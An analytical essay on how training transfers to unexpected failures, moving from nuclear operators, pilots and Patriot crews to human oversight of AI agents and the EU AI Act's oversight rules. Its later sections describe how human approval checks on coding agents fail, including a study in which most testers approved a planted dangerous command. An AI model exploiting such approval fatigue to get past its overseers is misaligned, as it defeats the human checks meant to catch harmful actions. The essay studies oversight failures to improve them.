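The NRC published its new licensing rule in March 1987. Within days it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators and their supervisors routinely slept on duty. Investigators found that for at least five months the crews had also been reading magazines, playing video games and having rubber-band fights. The NRC had never before closed a plant for operator misconduct.

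In 1984, years before the closure, INPO had reported a "pervasive unwillingness" among Peach Bottom's managers to enforce standards. After the closure it blamed the company's top executives, and the board replaced both the chairman and the president. Zack Pate, then INPO's president, said that the industry was now seeing events that nobody could trace to inadequate training.

Peach Bottom fits both the view that weak organisations cause accidents and the view that the limits of attention do. Night shifts in the control room were dull when nothing happened, and managers tolerated operators sleeping through them. The case is awkward for the training view because the crew could have been excellent in a simulator and still been unable to use those skills while asleep.

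From 1987 the NRC also required each operator to pass an exam run by its own staff at least once in the six-year life of a licence. Operators hated it, and one shift supervisor said the week of exams was worse than a year in Vietnam. The NRC dropped the general requirement in 1994. Its staff had found that many failures came from weak company programmes rather than weak individuals, so they preferred to spend their time inspecting the programmes.

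### What the shutdown figures measure

When a reactor detects a safety problem, it drops its control rods and stops within seconds, which engineers call a scram. Each scram puts heavy strain on the equipment, so a plant with many unplanned scrams has more chances for a serious accident. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, found that the risk of unplanned outages, most of which begin with a scram, fell substantially after the reforms.

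They followed 47 large American reactors through 5,349 periods of operation between 1976 and 1991. Dividing the outages they list under each cause by the time the reactors were running gives these rates:

| Unplanned outages per reactor-year of running | 1976–79 | 1980–85 | 1986–91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment failure | 8.3 | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| Operator error | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Other causes | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

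Outages caused by operator error fell by about three-quarters, and those caused by equipment failure by about three-fifths. Control-room training can do little to prevent equipment failures, so their decline is a rough measure of how much everything else improved, including maintenance and inspection. If outages from operator error had fallen by only three-fifths, there would have been about one every two years of running in the last period, instead of about one every three. Training may account for the difference, which is a small part of the total fall of six outages a year.

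Even that is uncertain, because some of the "other" outages may have been operator errors. Investigators could trace most of them neither to equipment nor to an operator. If every "other" outage was an operator error, then operator errors fell by only half, less than equipment failures did.

The timing of the improvement gives a little more support to training. After adjusting for how recently each plant had been refuelled and repaired, David and colleagues found that most of the improvement came after 1985, when simulators and accredited courses were spreading. It came mainly in the plants that had been worst before the accident, while most of the others showed no significant change. But in the late 1980s the NRC was also closing plants that it considered unsafe, some for years, and these closures would have produced much the same pattern.

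The trend continued, with unplanned scrams falling from more than 500 in 1985 to about 50 in 2007, according to the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*. Events with serious implications for safety fell from almost 2.5 per plant to 0.1 over the same period, and the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022) reports that they have stayed near zero for more than 25 years. *Operating Reactor Scrams*, on the trade site NukeWorker, lists 464 automatic scrams since 2011, or about 30 a year, so the industry has kept most of the gain.

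The NRC lists resident inspectors at every plant, prompt reporting, better use of data and attention to human performance among the causes. Risk analysis also helped. Blanco, Caro and Corbett examined more than 25,000 safety-related incidents from 1985 to 1998, and UCLA Anderson Review reports that incidents fell by 12% after a plant adopted a formal method of estimating what could go wrong.

A deeper problem with using these figures to test transfer is that a scram is closer to an event operators must respond to than to a failure in their response. The figures therefore show that operators now face far fewer emergencies, but not whether they would handle a strange one better than the crew of 1979 did. Operators who see a tenth as many scrams also get a tenth as much practice from them, so simulator training had to replace that lost practice before it could leave operators better prepared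 than they used to be.

### The same stall without a warning

In 2013, Casner and Geven, who later ran the 747 experiment on fading skills, worked with a third researcher to test how eighteen airline pilots responded to a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Every airline pilot trains for these events. The pilots responded well and much alike when the events came in the form they knew from their tests, but their responses were worse and varied a great deal when the same events came unexpectedly.

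These pilots still knew the procedures, since they had just carried them out. Of the four tasks an operator has to complete, they could choose and act, but only after somebody had in effect noticed and diagnosed the problem for them. An announced drill omits noticing and diagnosis, which also went wrong on Air France 447.

Annemarie Landman, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, also studied how pilots handle an unexpected stall. One pilot said afterwards that he had a different "mental image" of what was coming and had to change it quickly. Landman told PsyPost (2018) that skills practised only in predictable scenarios are "brittle". But she said it was still unclear how to train people for surprise, including whether instructors had to surprise them or put them under stress. Regulators in Europe and the United States had already decided to make such training compulsory.

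### Thirty minutes of varied practice

Landman's next experiment compared two ways of spending the same half-hour in a simulator. Twenty airline pilots flew a light twin-propeller aircraft whose handling was largely unfamiliar to them. Over 14 short flights, they all practised the same kinds of failure: the loss of one engine, on take-off or in the air, and a damaged rudder.

Instructors told ten pilots what would fail and how to respond, and had them practise each failure in long runs. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong, and got the explanation after their first attempt. Their failures came in a mixed order, and the timing, wind and affected side varied.

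The main test combined the failures in a new way. One engine slowly lost more than half its power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The stronger engine then tends to turn and roll the aircraft towards the weaker side. The pilot can resist this with the controls, but they work less well at low speed, so a pilot who slows down for landing and then adds power can lose control. No one had taught the pilots how to land in this condition, so they had to work it out from what they had practised.

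| | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Lost control in the air | 0 | 4 |
| Average power on the good engine as speed fell to 80 knots | 19% | 56% |

This is a very large effect for half an hour of training. With so few pilots, the true difference in successful landings could be anywhere from about 27 to 86 percentage points, but even 27 points would be worth having. Three of the pilots who had predictable practice responded to the loss of control by adding power, which made it worse. The operators at Three Mile Island also responded in a way that would have been right in a more familiar situation.

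The pilots with varied practice had done worse during the practice, because they took longer to identify what had failed. An airline that judged its courses by how well trainees perform in them would probably choose the predictable course, and so would a regulator that counted passes in a standard test.

The experiment also suggests a limit to this benefit. In another test, the speed indicator slowly drifted away from the true speed, a fault neither group had practised. The pilots with varied practice identified it after 118 seconds on average and the others after 136, a difference that could easily be chance. The pilots transferred their understanding of uneven thrust, but the experiment gives no good reason to believe in a general skill of coping with surprise. It was too small, however, to rule out a useful benefit.

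The experiment has other limits. The test came straight after the practice, so nobody knows whether the advantage would last until the next annual check. The pilots flew alone, so the result may not hold for airliners, which have two pilots. The researchers changed both the predictability and the variety of the practice, so they cannot tell which mattered more. They also moved three experienced pilots, two of them instructors, into the group with predictable practice to balance the groups, but this should have helped that group if it had any effect.

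In the 747 experiment, by contrast, practice with puzzling instrument readings in recurrent training did not seem to help the pilots, though that practice may have been rare or as predictable as the rest of their training. Still, no one has yet shown that the half-hour advantage seen in the laboratory persists for years in airline service.

### Meeting a failure or hearing about it

Varied practice can help an operator who has noticed a problem. Complacent operators may not notice one, and the remedy for them would be to learn in training that the machine sometimes fails. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 people who ran a simulated process plant. An automatic aid raised alarms and suggested what was wrong. Such an aid can miss a fault entirely, or raise the alarm but misdiagnose the fault.

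Some trainees experienced missed alarms during training, while others only heard that failures could happen. The first group later checked the plant more carefully for faults that triggered no alarm and overlooked fewer of them. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the second group did and were no less likely to follow a wrong one.

In a companion experiment, also with 24 people, trainees experienced rare failures of an aid that gave advice on diagnosing faults. They then checked its advice more thoroughly, although some complacency remained. The two results are consistent if people learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail. This learning is useful but transfers narrowly, so a company would have to anticipate every way its machine can fail and have trainees experience each one.

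The comparison with people who were only told about failures is the most practical part, because many companies warn their operators in a manual or a slide that the system can make mistakes. Such a warning evidently does less than one bad experience. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which Manzey co-wrote two years later, concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias. That may be true, but this finding shows that the right exercise can reduce some of the behaviour that leads to it. The participants had only just finished training, though. Months without a failure might restore their trust in the machine, which these experiments did not test.

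### Patriot crews who did what they had learned

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can detect and classify objects in the sky and launch missiles at them with little human help, while a crew supervises. On 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet after mistaking it for an Iraqi missile designed to destroy air-defence systems, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. In early April another crew shot down a US Navy F/A-18. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names the three men killed in the two shootings as Kevin Main, David Williams and Nathan White.

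John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, helped assess how the crews had performed. Two of the Patriots' approximately eleven engagements in the war, or 18%, involved friendly aircraft. The underlying rate is very uncertain with so few engagements, but the share was high enough to alarm the Army.

*Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, says the crews "did what they had been trained to do", and what the Patriot's culture and commanders had encouraged. Drills teach a crew to respond quickly and correctly to a target that the computer has classified, which is the right preparation when the classification is right. When the computer mistakes a friendly jet for a missile, a better-drilled crew will only shoot it down sooner.

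In later work on training, Hawley distinguishes routine expertise from adaptive expertise. Routine expertise makes a person fast and accurate at familiar problems, while adaptive expertise also lets them recognize an unfamiliar problem and change the plan. For a Patriot crew, adaptive expertise would include knowing what sort of aircraft the computer tends to misidentify and whether an enemy missile is plausible at a given place and time. Operators can't learn this by repeating the firing sequence.

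His team recommended that the Army re-examine how much expertise such a system requires and change the automation so that operators would have effective control. CNAS (2017), the think tank that published a later report by Hawley, describes the causes as a mixture of human and machine failures. An Army briefing in 2003 supports that description. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the briefing called the electronic means of telling friend from enemy unreliable and mentioned jammed communications and "atrophied" air-defence skills.

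A crew that believes a missile is coming straight at it has little time to think like an expert. Training can make it more likely that someone doubts the computer in those seconds, but it can't supply information that the displays leave out. Hawley's explanation is an informed judgement about two shootings, and nobody tested it by giving some crews deeper training and comparing them with others. It does get some support from the pilots whose practice had been predictable, who made a very similar mistake when they added power at the wrong moment.

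### Unrehearsed or unforeseen

How well training carries over seems to depend on what the new failure has in common with the ones people practised. Announced drills prepare people well for the same event in the same form, but noticeably less well for the same event when it comes as a surprise. Varied practice can prepare people well for a new combination of faults that follow a familiar principle. There is little evidence that any course prepares people for a fault that has nothing in common with what they practised.

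The last limit concerns faults that nobody could have imagined, but somebody knew about most of the failures in this and earlier sections. Air France's own pilots had reported iced probes, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a runaway stabiliser, and Dunn had written his memo. The crews faced these failures in a confusing form, with other alarms sounding, and varied practice can help with that kind of novelty. For such accidents, the main obstacle is getting knowledge from the people who have it to the people who design the exercises. Perrow's argument still holds for the rest. Nobody knows how many those are, and if they made up most severe accidents, the case for training would fail.

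Real emergencies are too rare to show soon whether varied training helps. If it halved the probability of operator failure in surprising emergencies, from 10% to 5%, researchers would need about 430 emergencies handled by crews with each kind of training to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The total, about 860, is roughly fifty times the seventeen icing events that the BEA collected after Air France 447.

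The nuclear record has the same weakness. American power reactors had run for very roughly 500 reactor-years before Three Mile Island, and they have run for about 4,500 since without another such accident. If the risk had never changed and only one accident was going to happen, the chance of it happening in the early period would still have been one in ten. So even 47 years without another are only moderate evidence that such accidents became less likely, and we can't tell from them whether any improvement came from the simulators, the inspectors or the new procedures.

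Simulators can provide the missing data for any failure that someone thinks to program. An airline or utility could test crews a year after varied training, using a fault chosen by people outside the training department, and compare them with crews who took the standard course. It would need about thirty crews in each group to detect a difference half as large as the one in Landman's experiment.

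## Does expertise make people reliable supervisors of AI?

An instructor who plants a fault in a flight simulator knows how the crew should respond, but people who supervise an AI model often have no such standard. Many different versions of a patient summary or a piece of software can be acceptable. A wrong version can read as smoothly as a right one, and no alarm alerts the supervisor to an error such as a made-up drug interaction.

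AI agents also produce more than a person can read. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe a rapid stream of plans, tool calls and results that the operator has to follow while the agent works. They add that the operator is now often also the user, who wants the task finished but is supposed to stop it when something looks wrong.

An operator can be an expert on the subject or on the AI. The doctors in the experiments below knew medicine, but most were new to the AI they supervised. Most of the programmers had used AI agents for months.

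### Forty heart sounds

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. They told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but they had edited its advice by hand so that it was right 90%, 60%, 50% and then 0% of the time over four blocks of ten recordings. In the last block, the picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was broken.

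The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and the AI's advice in the last block was always wrong, so they must have followed it 42% of the time. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed.

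Half the physicians had to give their own answer before they saw the advice. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, and it is meant to make people think for themselves. It did not help these physicians, who scored 52% in the last block, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first, although a gap that wide between two groups of 24 would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Their initial answers were about as accurate at the end of the experiment as at the start, so they still had the skill, but they gave up correct answers when the advice contradicted them.

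By contrast, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes physicians who deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement, especially when the suggestion came with an explanation. The heart-sound AI gave only a one-word verdict, which may partly explain the different result.

### When it makes sense to defer

The physicians' trust in the AI was partly reasonable given what they had been told. Take a physician who is right 80% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent, only the AI is right in 0.96 × 0.20, or 19.2%, of cases, and only the physician is right in 0.04 × 0.80, or 3.2%. The AI should therefore be right in six out of seven disagreements. For an expert who is right 95% of the time, the AI should be right in only 56% of disagreements, so the expert has good reason to listen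 to the recording again.

This advantage disappears if the AI improves. The same expert would be wrong in 84% of disagreements with an AI that is right 99% of the time. Subject knowledge gives people grounds to overrule an AI only while they are roughly as good as it is, and many AI systems are overtaking them.

A single disagreement is weak evidence of a malfunction, but a run of them is much stronger. The following table uses invented physicians and the AI's actual reliability in each block:

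| Physician's own accuracy | Disagreements in 10 cases: AI 90% right | AI 60% right | AI 50% right | AI 0% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 3.8 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| 80% | 2.6 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 95% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 9.5 |

The best physician would see disagreements triple between the first and second blocks, while the weakest would see hardly any change because their own errors already cause so many disagreements. Expertise therefore makes a failing machine easier to detect, at least for someone who counts the disagreements.

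However, a physician who suddenly disagrees with the AI eight times in ten can also conclude that their own judgment is at fault. This seems to have happened to some extent, because the physicians who answered first became less confident in their own answers by the third block, while their trust in the AI had clearly fallen only by the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% made physicians doubt themselves before they doubted the system.

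### Specialists and trainees

The heart-sound experiment found no effect of experience, but it included too few experienced doctors to reliably detect even a fairly large one. Of the 48 "physicians", only 11 were experienced doctors, while 19 were residents and 18 were final-year medical students.

Radiologists provide a better comparison. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

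| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced when the AI was wrong, but the two groups' accuracy differed by less than three percentage points when it was right. A hospital that assessed its staff only on cases the AI got right would therefore conclude that beginners supervise it about as well as veterans.

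The veterans still misread about 55% of the mammograms on which the AI's suggestion was wrong, compared with 80% for the beginners. These figures are the operator failure probabilities described earlier. They overstate the harm done by the AI because they include some mammograms that the radiologists would have misread without any advice. But the veterans read 82% of the other mammograms correctly, which suggests that most of their errors when the AI was wrong came from following its suggestions.

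Wrong suggestions were also much more common than in a product a hospital would buy. Given how people respond to rare targets, radiologists might be even less suspicious after months of good advice. Employers also can't assume that doctors will learn from the AI's mistakes. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) concluded in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians, too, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

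### A traffic light for trained doctors

Doctors can also learn about the AI itself. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, recruited 72 physicians who had already trained in using AI models. According to the study's ClinicalTrialsFinder listing, participants needed at least ten hours of instruction, including hands-on practice.

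Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a coloured light for each case that indicated how far to trust the recommendation. The light was based on the average rating from three other AI models.

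Qazi and colleagues report that physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The cues probably help, though the benefit could be small.

Both groups had the training, so the trial can't measure its effect. It does suggest that physicians still had room to improve after ten hours of training, and that a signal about which case to check can provide some of that improvement. The light serves as an alarm, which AI errors normally lack. But if all three models share ChatGPT's mistake, the light will be green, and a physician who has learned to rely on it may check less carefully than before. Because half the cases contained errors, the trial also provides little evidence about how doctors would treat the light after a thousand correct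 recommendations.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues go further than any of these experiments, arguing that supervising AI agents damages the abilities that supervision requires ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They extend Bainbridge's irony from process plants to AI agents in a three-part argument.

Agents ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve. Users also do less of the work themselves, so they lose practice at weighing evidence and finding faults. If a company trains its models on what users approve, tired users will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the next model may be harder to check.

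The paper reports no experiment of its own, so its argument depends on the studies it cites. As evidence for the loss of skill, it cites the Polish colonoscopy study, which a larger Norwegian trial has since made less alarming, and a study in which people who wrote essays with an AI had weaker connectivity in brain recordings. Those people were not supervising the AI, and the recordings did not measure whether they could still catch an error. For the loss of attention, much of the paper's evidence on agents comes from interviews and programmers' own accounts. Mitchell and colleagues themselves describe the effect on training as a potential feedback loop.

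None of this evidence comes from following people over months of supervising agents and testing whether they get worse at it. The claim that they do combines a decline within a single session, which rest could cure, with a lasting loss of ability. There is good reason to expect the decline within a session, but the evidence for a lasting loss in people who supervise agents is still indirect.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise while it carries out a long plan. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. They might supervise agents differently, for instance by no longer approving each step, and records of how programmers work suggest that many do this.

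Mitchell and colleagues propose, among other remedies, that users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Half the physicians in the heart-sound experiment did this, and the results were disappointing.

### One dangerous command

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, used to ask for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this led to approval fatigue, in which people approve so many requests that they stop looking closely.

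Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the best measurements of the problem so far. Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show that they were careless, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. So Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers, who believed they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

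At that rate, it would take sixteen independent reviewers to have a 90% chance of stopping the command. But real reviewers would not be independent, because they would all be clicking through the same routine requests.

Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests. This looks like the wearing down that Mitchell and colleagues describe. But each tester saw only one such command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who click quickly may be more likely to reach 50 requests. Even among the early testers, 83% approved the command, so fatigue could explain at most 12 points of the later group's 95% failure rate.

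The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a deleted file would have had no consequences for them, and people may be more careful with their own work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was announcing that an automatic check would replace most of these requests. The experiment did not compare experienced testers with beginners, so it can't show whether expertise helps.

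Another figure from the same announcement suggests that expertise might help when people review plans. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, but only 3% of the individual actions. Many of those rejections were probably about taste or priorities rather than safety. Still, people evidently read a plan and form an opinion about it, which few of them seem to do with a shell command.

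### What careful programmers don't check

A survey of 203 programmers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, supports this distinction. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote. Yet 61% of these careful reviewers often approved at least one type of action, such as running a destructive command or reading a file of passwords, without looking closely. The share among the less careful reviewers was 67%, not significantly different.

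A programmer who would never accept unread code may still approve a command without checking whether it deletes that code. Reviewing code is not enough to catch harmful commands, because a command can destroy data or leak a secret without leaving any trace in the finished program. Only 20% of those surveyed said they logged or audited what their agents did.

Programmers who knew about the dangers were not more careful either. Of those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more carelessly. Programmers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny for six of the seven types of action. This is probably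 the survey's most worrying result, although people who think hard about safety may also be more willing to admit to lapses.

These findings rely on people's own reports of their behaviour, and the sample was not representative. The researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered implausibly fast. One exception was that programmers who inspected "diffs" (line-by-line comparisons of the code before and after a change) were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action unread, perhaps because they had something concrete to look at.

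Interviews give a more sympathetic picture of why experts skip the checks. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 programmers in the summer of 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, one of the main studies behind Mitchell and colleagues' argument. Thirteen had at least seven years' experience. The programmers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and when they did, they mostly glanced at its log. Many judged the result by shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent had followed its plan or that code was correct if it passed the tests.

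But the programmers had often done a lot of supervising before the agent started coding. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, argued with it about the design and cut the work into small pieces they could test separately. An agent finishes a small piece quickly, so there is less reason to watch it. Afterwards, some programmers read every line of code that would go into a larger system but let an agent "run wild" on a prototype nobody would depend on. These are sensible ways to use limited attention, as long as the programmer is right about which work is unimportant.

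*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from 13 observed working sessions and a survey of 99 experienced programmers. The programmers planned the work, supervised actively and kept agents away from complex tasks and the most important parts of their software. Neither study supports the idea that experts have given up control, but both describe the agents of 2025, which could do less on their own than later ones. In the interview study, 12 of the 17 people interviewed worked for Microsoft, as did the interviewers. None of the researchers in either study measured how many errors the programmers missed.

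Programmers themselves are not confident that expertise makes them reliable supervisors of AI. In a survey of 21 experienced users reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 13 mentioned subtle bugs that pass review, the most common worry, and 12 worried about losing their own understanding of the code. Even so, only a minority wanted an agent to check in more often than at key milestones.

### What changes with experience

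Anthropic's usage data show the same shift from approving each step to intervening when necessary. According to The Decoder, new users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. jc-aiwiki, summarising the same February 2026 Anthropic report, puts the share at over 40% for people with at least 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for beginners.

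The data are consistent with the optimistic view that experts have learned to ignore routine requests and watch for real trouble, but there are more mundane explanations too. People who have turned off approval requests can object only by interrupting, so they should interrupt more even if they pay no more attention than before. People who dislike working with agents are also unlikely to reach 750 sessions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reproduced in The Greek Courier, acknowledges that because manual approval was the default, some of the change may just be people adjusting a setting to suit themselves.

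Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) compares users by expertise across about 400,000 sessions, using an AI model to rate how well each user understood the task. Novices achieved what they wanted, with firm evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level and above. When a session ran into trouble, novices succeeded 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices gave up on 19% of the troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

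A working knowledge of the subject seems to matter a lot, but deep mastery adds little. Working knowledge also matters more than being a professional programmer, since people in other occupations succeeded almost as often. Part of the pattern may be circular, because a session that goes badly can make anyone look like a novice, and the model rated users as more expert if they tended to correct Claude rather than be corrected by it.

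More importantly, a session can count as a success even when oversight was poor, as when a program passes its tests despite a hidden security flaw. Experts' prompts also create more to check, typically setting off 12 actions and about 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice's. At 240 words a minute, an expert would need about 13 minutes to read the output from one prompt.

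Human review does sometimes succeed, however. The UK AI Security Institute reported a test incident in 2026 in which a human reviewer refused a harmful change. Such cases are easy to overlook, as are the malfunctions that pilots quietly correct.

### Where expertise pays off

Expertise improves judgement, but this helps only with the requests a supervisor examines. An operator who properly examines 15% of an agent's requests and recognises 80% of the dangerous ones among them would stop 12% of dangerous actions. Training that raised recognition to 95% would increase that share to only 14%. If the operator instead reviewed a few large decisions and properly examined 90% of them, the same training would raise the share from 72% to 86%.

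The numbers are invented, but they fit the evidence fairly well. Experts are better than novices at planning a task, recovering from trouble and spotting a misread mammogram, but there is no good evidence that they are better at judging the two-hundredth command of the day. An employer who hires experts to click through permission requests is paying for skills that the job mostly doesn't use.

Expertise also has a limit that training can't remove. Once an AI is more accurate than the best available specialist, a specialist who disagrees with it will usually be wrong. The specialist can still help by knowing where the AI tends to fail, or by having information it lacks, such as what the patient looks like. The doctors in these experiments had little chance to use either, because they worked from recordings, images or written cases and had no long experience of the AI's mistakes.

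### Six months of planted failures

None of these studies compared trained and untrained supervisors over months of ordinary work in which the AI rarely fails, which is the comparison that would matter most to an employer. Schlicker and colleagues had no group with special training in oversight, and everyone in Qazi and colleagues' study had training in AI. Anthropic's testers each encountered only one dangerous command, and its usage data can't show which errors people missed.

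Such an experiment would be fairly simple to design. An employer would randomly assign half of its operators to a course on how the AI fails, where they would experience some failures as well as hear about them. Researchers would then plant about one failure a month in each operator's normal work and record whether the operator caught it. As in Anthropic's study, they could change only what appears on the screen, so that approving a planted failure would do no harm. Including both specialists and newcomers in each half would show whether the course can replace subject knowledge or only adds to it.

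If training doubled the share of failures people caught, from 15% to 30%, a six-month study with about forty people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Showing that the benefit lasted into the final two months would take about seventy per group. Both estimates allow for some people being consistently better than others. Anthropic recruited more than seven times as many testers for one session each.

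## What should be required of the people who supervise AI?

In the United States, a person must pass tests under rules set by a regulator before commanding an airline flight or operating a utility's nuclear reactor. From the end of 2027, a European bank that uses AI to judge who is creditworthy will have to assign someone competent to oversee it, but nobody will have to test that person.

| | US airline captains | US reactor operators | Overseers of high-risk AI in the EU |
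|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Airline transport pilot certificate, normally after 1,500 flying hours | Written exam, operating test and medical, for one plant only | "Necessary" competence, training and authority |
| Simulator practice | A simulator course or a further check every 6 months | A list of failures, each every one or two years | None required |
| Retest | Every 12 months | Operating test every year, written exam at least every two years | None required |
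| Examiner | The airline's check pilots, whom the regulator approves | The plant's owner under the regulator's supervision, or the regulator itself | Nobody |
| Who can withdraw permission | Federal Aviation Administration | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | No licence exists; the employer can reassign the person |

The rules for reactor operators are the strictest. Under the NRC's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses*, candidates take a written exam that covers subjects from reactor physics to emergency procedures and draws partly on reports of past incidents. They must then show, in a simulator or at the plant, that they can interpret alarms and control the reactor in an emergency. Someone who fails can reapply after two months. The wait is six months after a second failure and two years after each further one.

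A licence lasts six years and ends early if the operator leaves the company. eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses*, part of the US government's online collection of federal rules, lists 27 operations and failures for operators to practise. Training covers twelve of them every year, including small coolant leaks and the behaviour of coolant that has started to boil, which confused the crew at Three Mile Island. It covers the failure of an automatic control system every two years. A company can replace this list with its own programme if it bases the programme on an analysis of the job and the NRC approves it.

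Operators must also work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Those who fall short must work 40 hours under supervision before they can return. The rule is based on the sensible assumption that skills fade, but an uneventful shift gives an operator little practice at handling emergencies.

The rules for captains are similar. They need a check in their own type of aircraft every 12 months, and another check or a simulator course within the past six months, according to LegalFix's *§ 121.441*. One captain, writing in Flying's *Salt Lake CQ, and Skiing Too*, describes two days in the simulator every six months. The airline provides the check pilots, who certify the crew's proficiency under the rules in eCFR.

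These regimes do not prevent every accident. The Air France 447 co-pilots met the legal requirements to fly, and the NRC's exams did not stop operators at Peach Bottom from sleeping on duty. But the regimes require a company to check regularly whether its operators can handle a list of failures, and they give someone outside the company the power to intervene.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 splits responsibility for the oversight of high-risk AI systems between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

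The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed both articles without changing their wording. For uses such as hiring, credit and policing, the duties start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, calls the postponement of the high-risk rules the most consequential of the changes. The EU's stated reasons include delays to the technical standards that companies would use to comply.

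Some systems may remain exempt for much longer. The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before the new dates only if its design later changes significantly. A company could therefore keep using hiring software released in 2027 for years without any duty under Article 26 to find a competent overseer. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

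The amendments weakened Article 4, which covers AI literacy and applies to AI systems of every kind. Companies used to have a duty to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they have to "take measures to support" its development, but they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The EU argued that the old duty did not suit every company and was a burden on small ones. The change is reasonable for a shop whose staff use a chatbot to write advertisements, and it leaves the stricter duty in Article 26 in place. But a company can now satisfy Article 4 by sending its staff on a course, whatever they learn there.

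### What "competence" leaves open

The Act doesn't define the competence that Article 26 requires. It sets no minimum training, exam, pass mark or retest, and it doesn't require deployers to record how many of the system's errors their overseers catch. Its most specific staffing rule is for remote biometric identification, where two competent people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

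The more serious gap is that neither article requires anyone to test the system together with the people who will oversee it. If an independent body assesses a high-risk system before it goes on sale, it examines the design and the provider's quality controls, but not the people customers will later assign to oversee it. The provider can assume these people will be competent, while the deployer can assume that competent people are able to oversee the system. Boeing made a similar assumption when it expected pilots to correct MCAS within four seconds.

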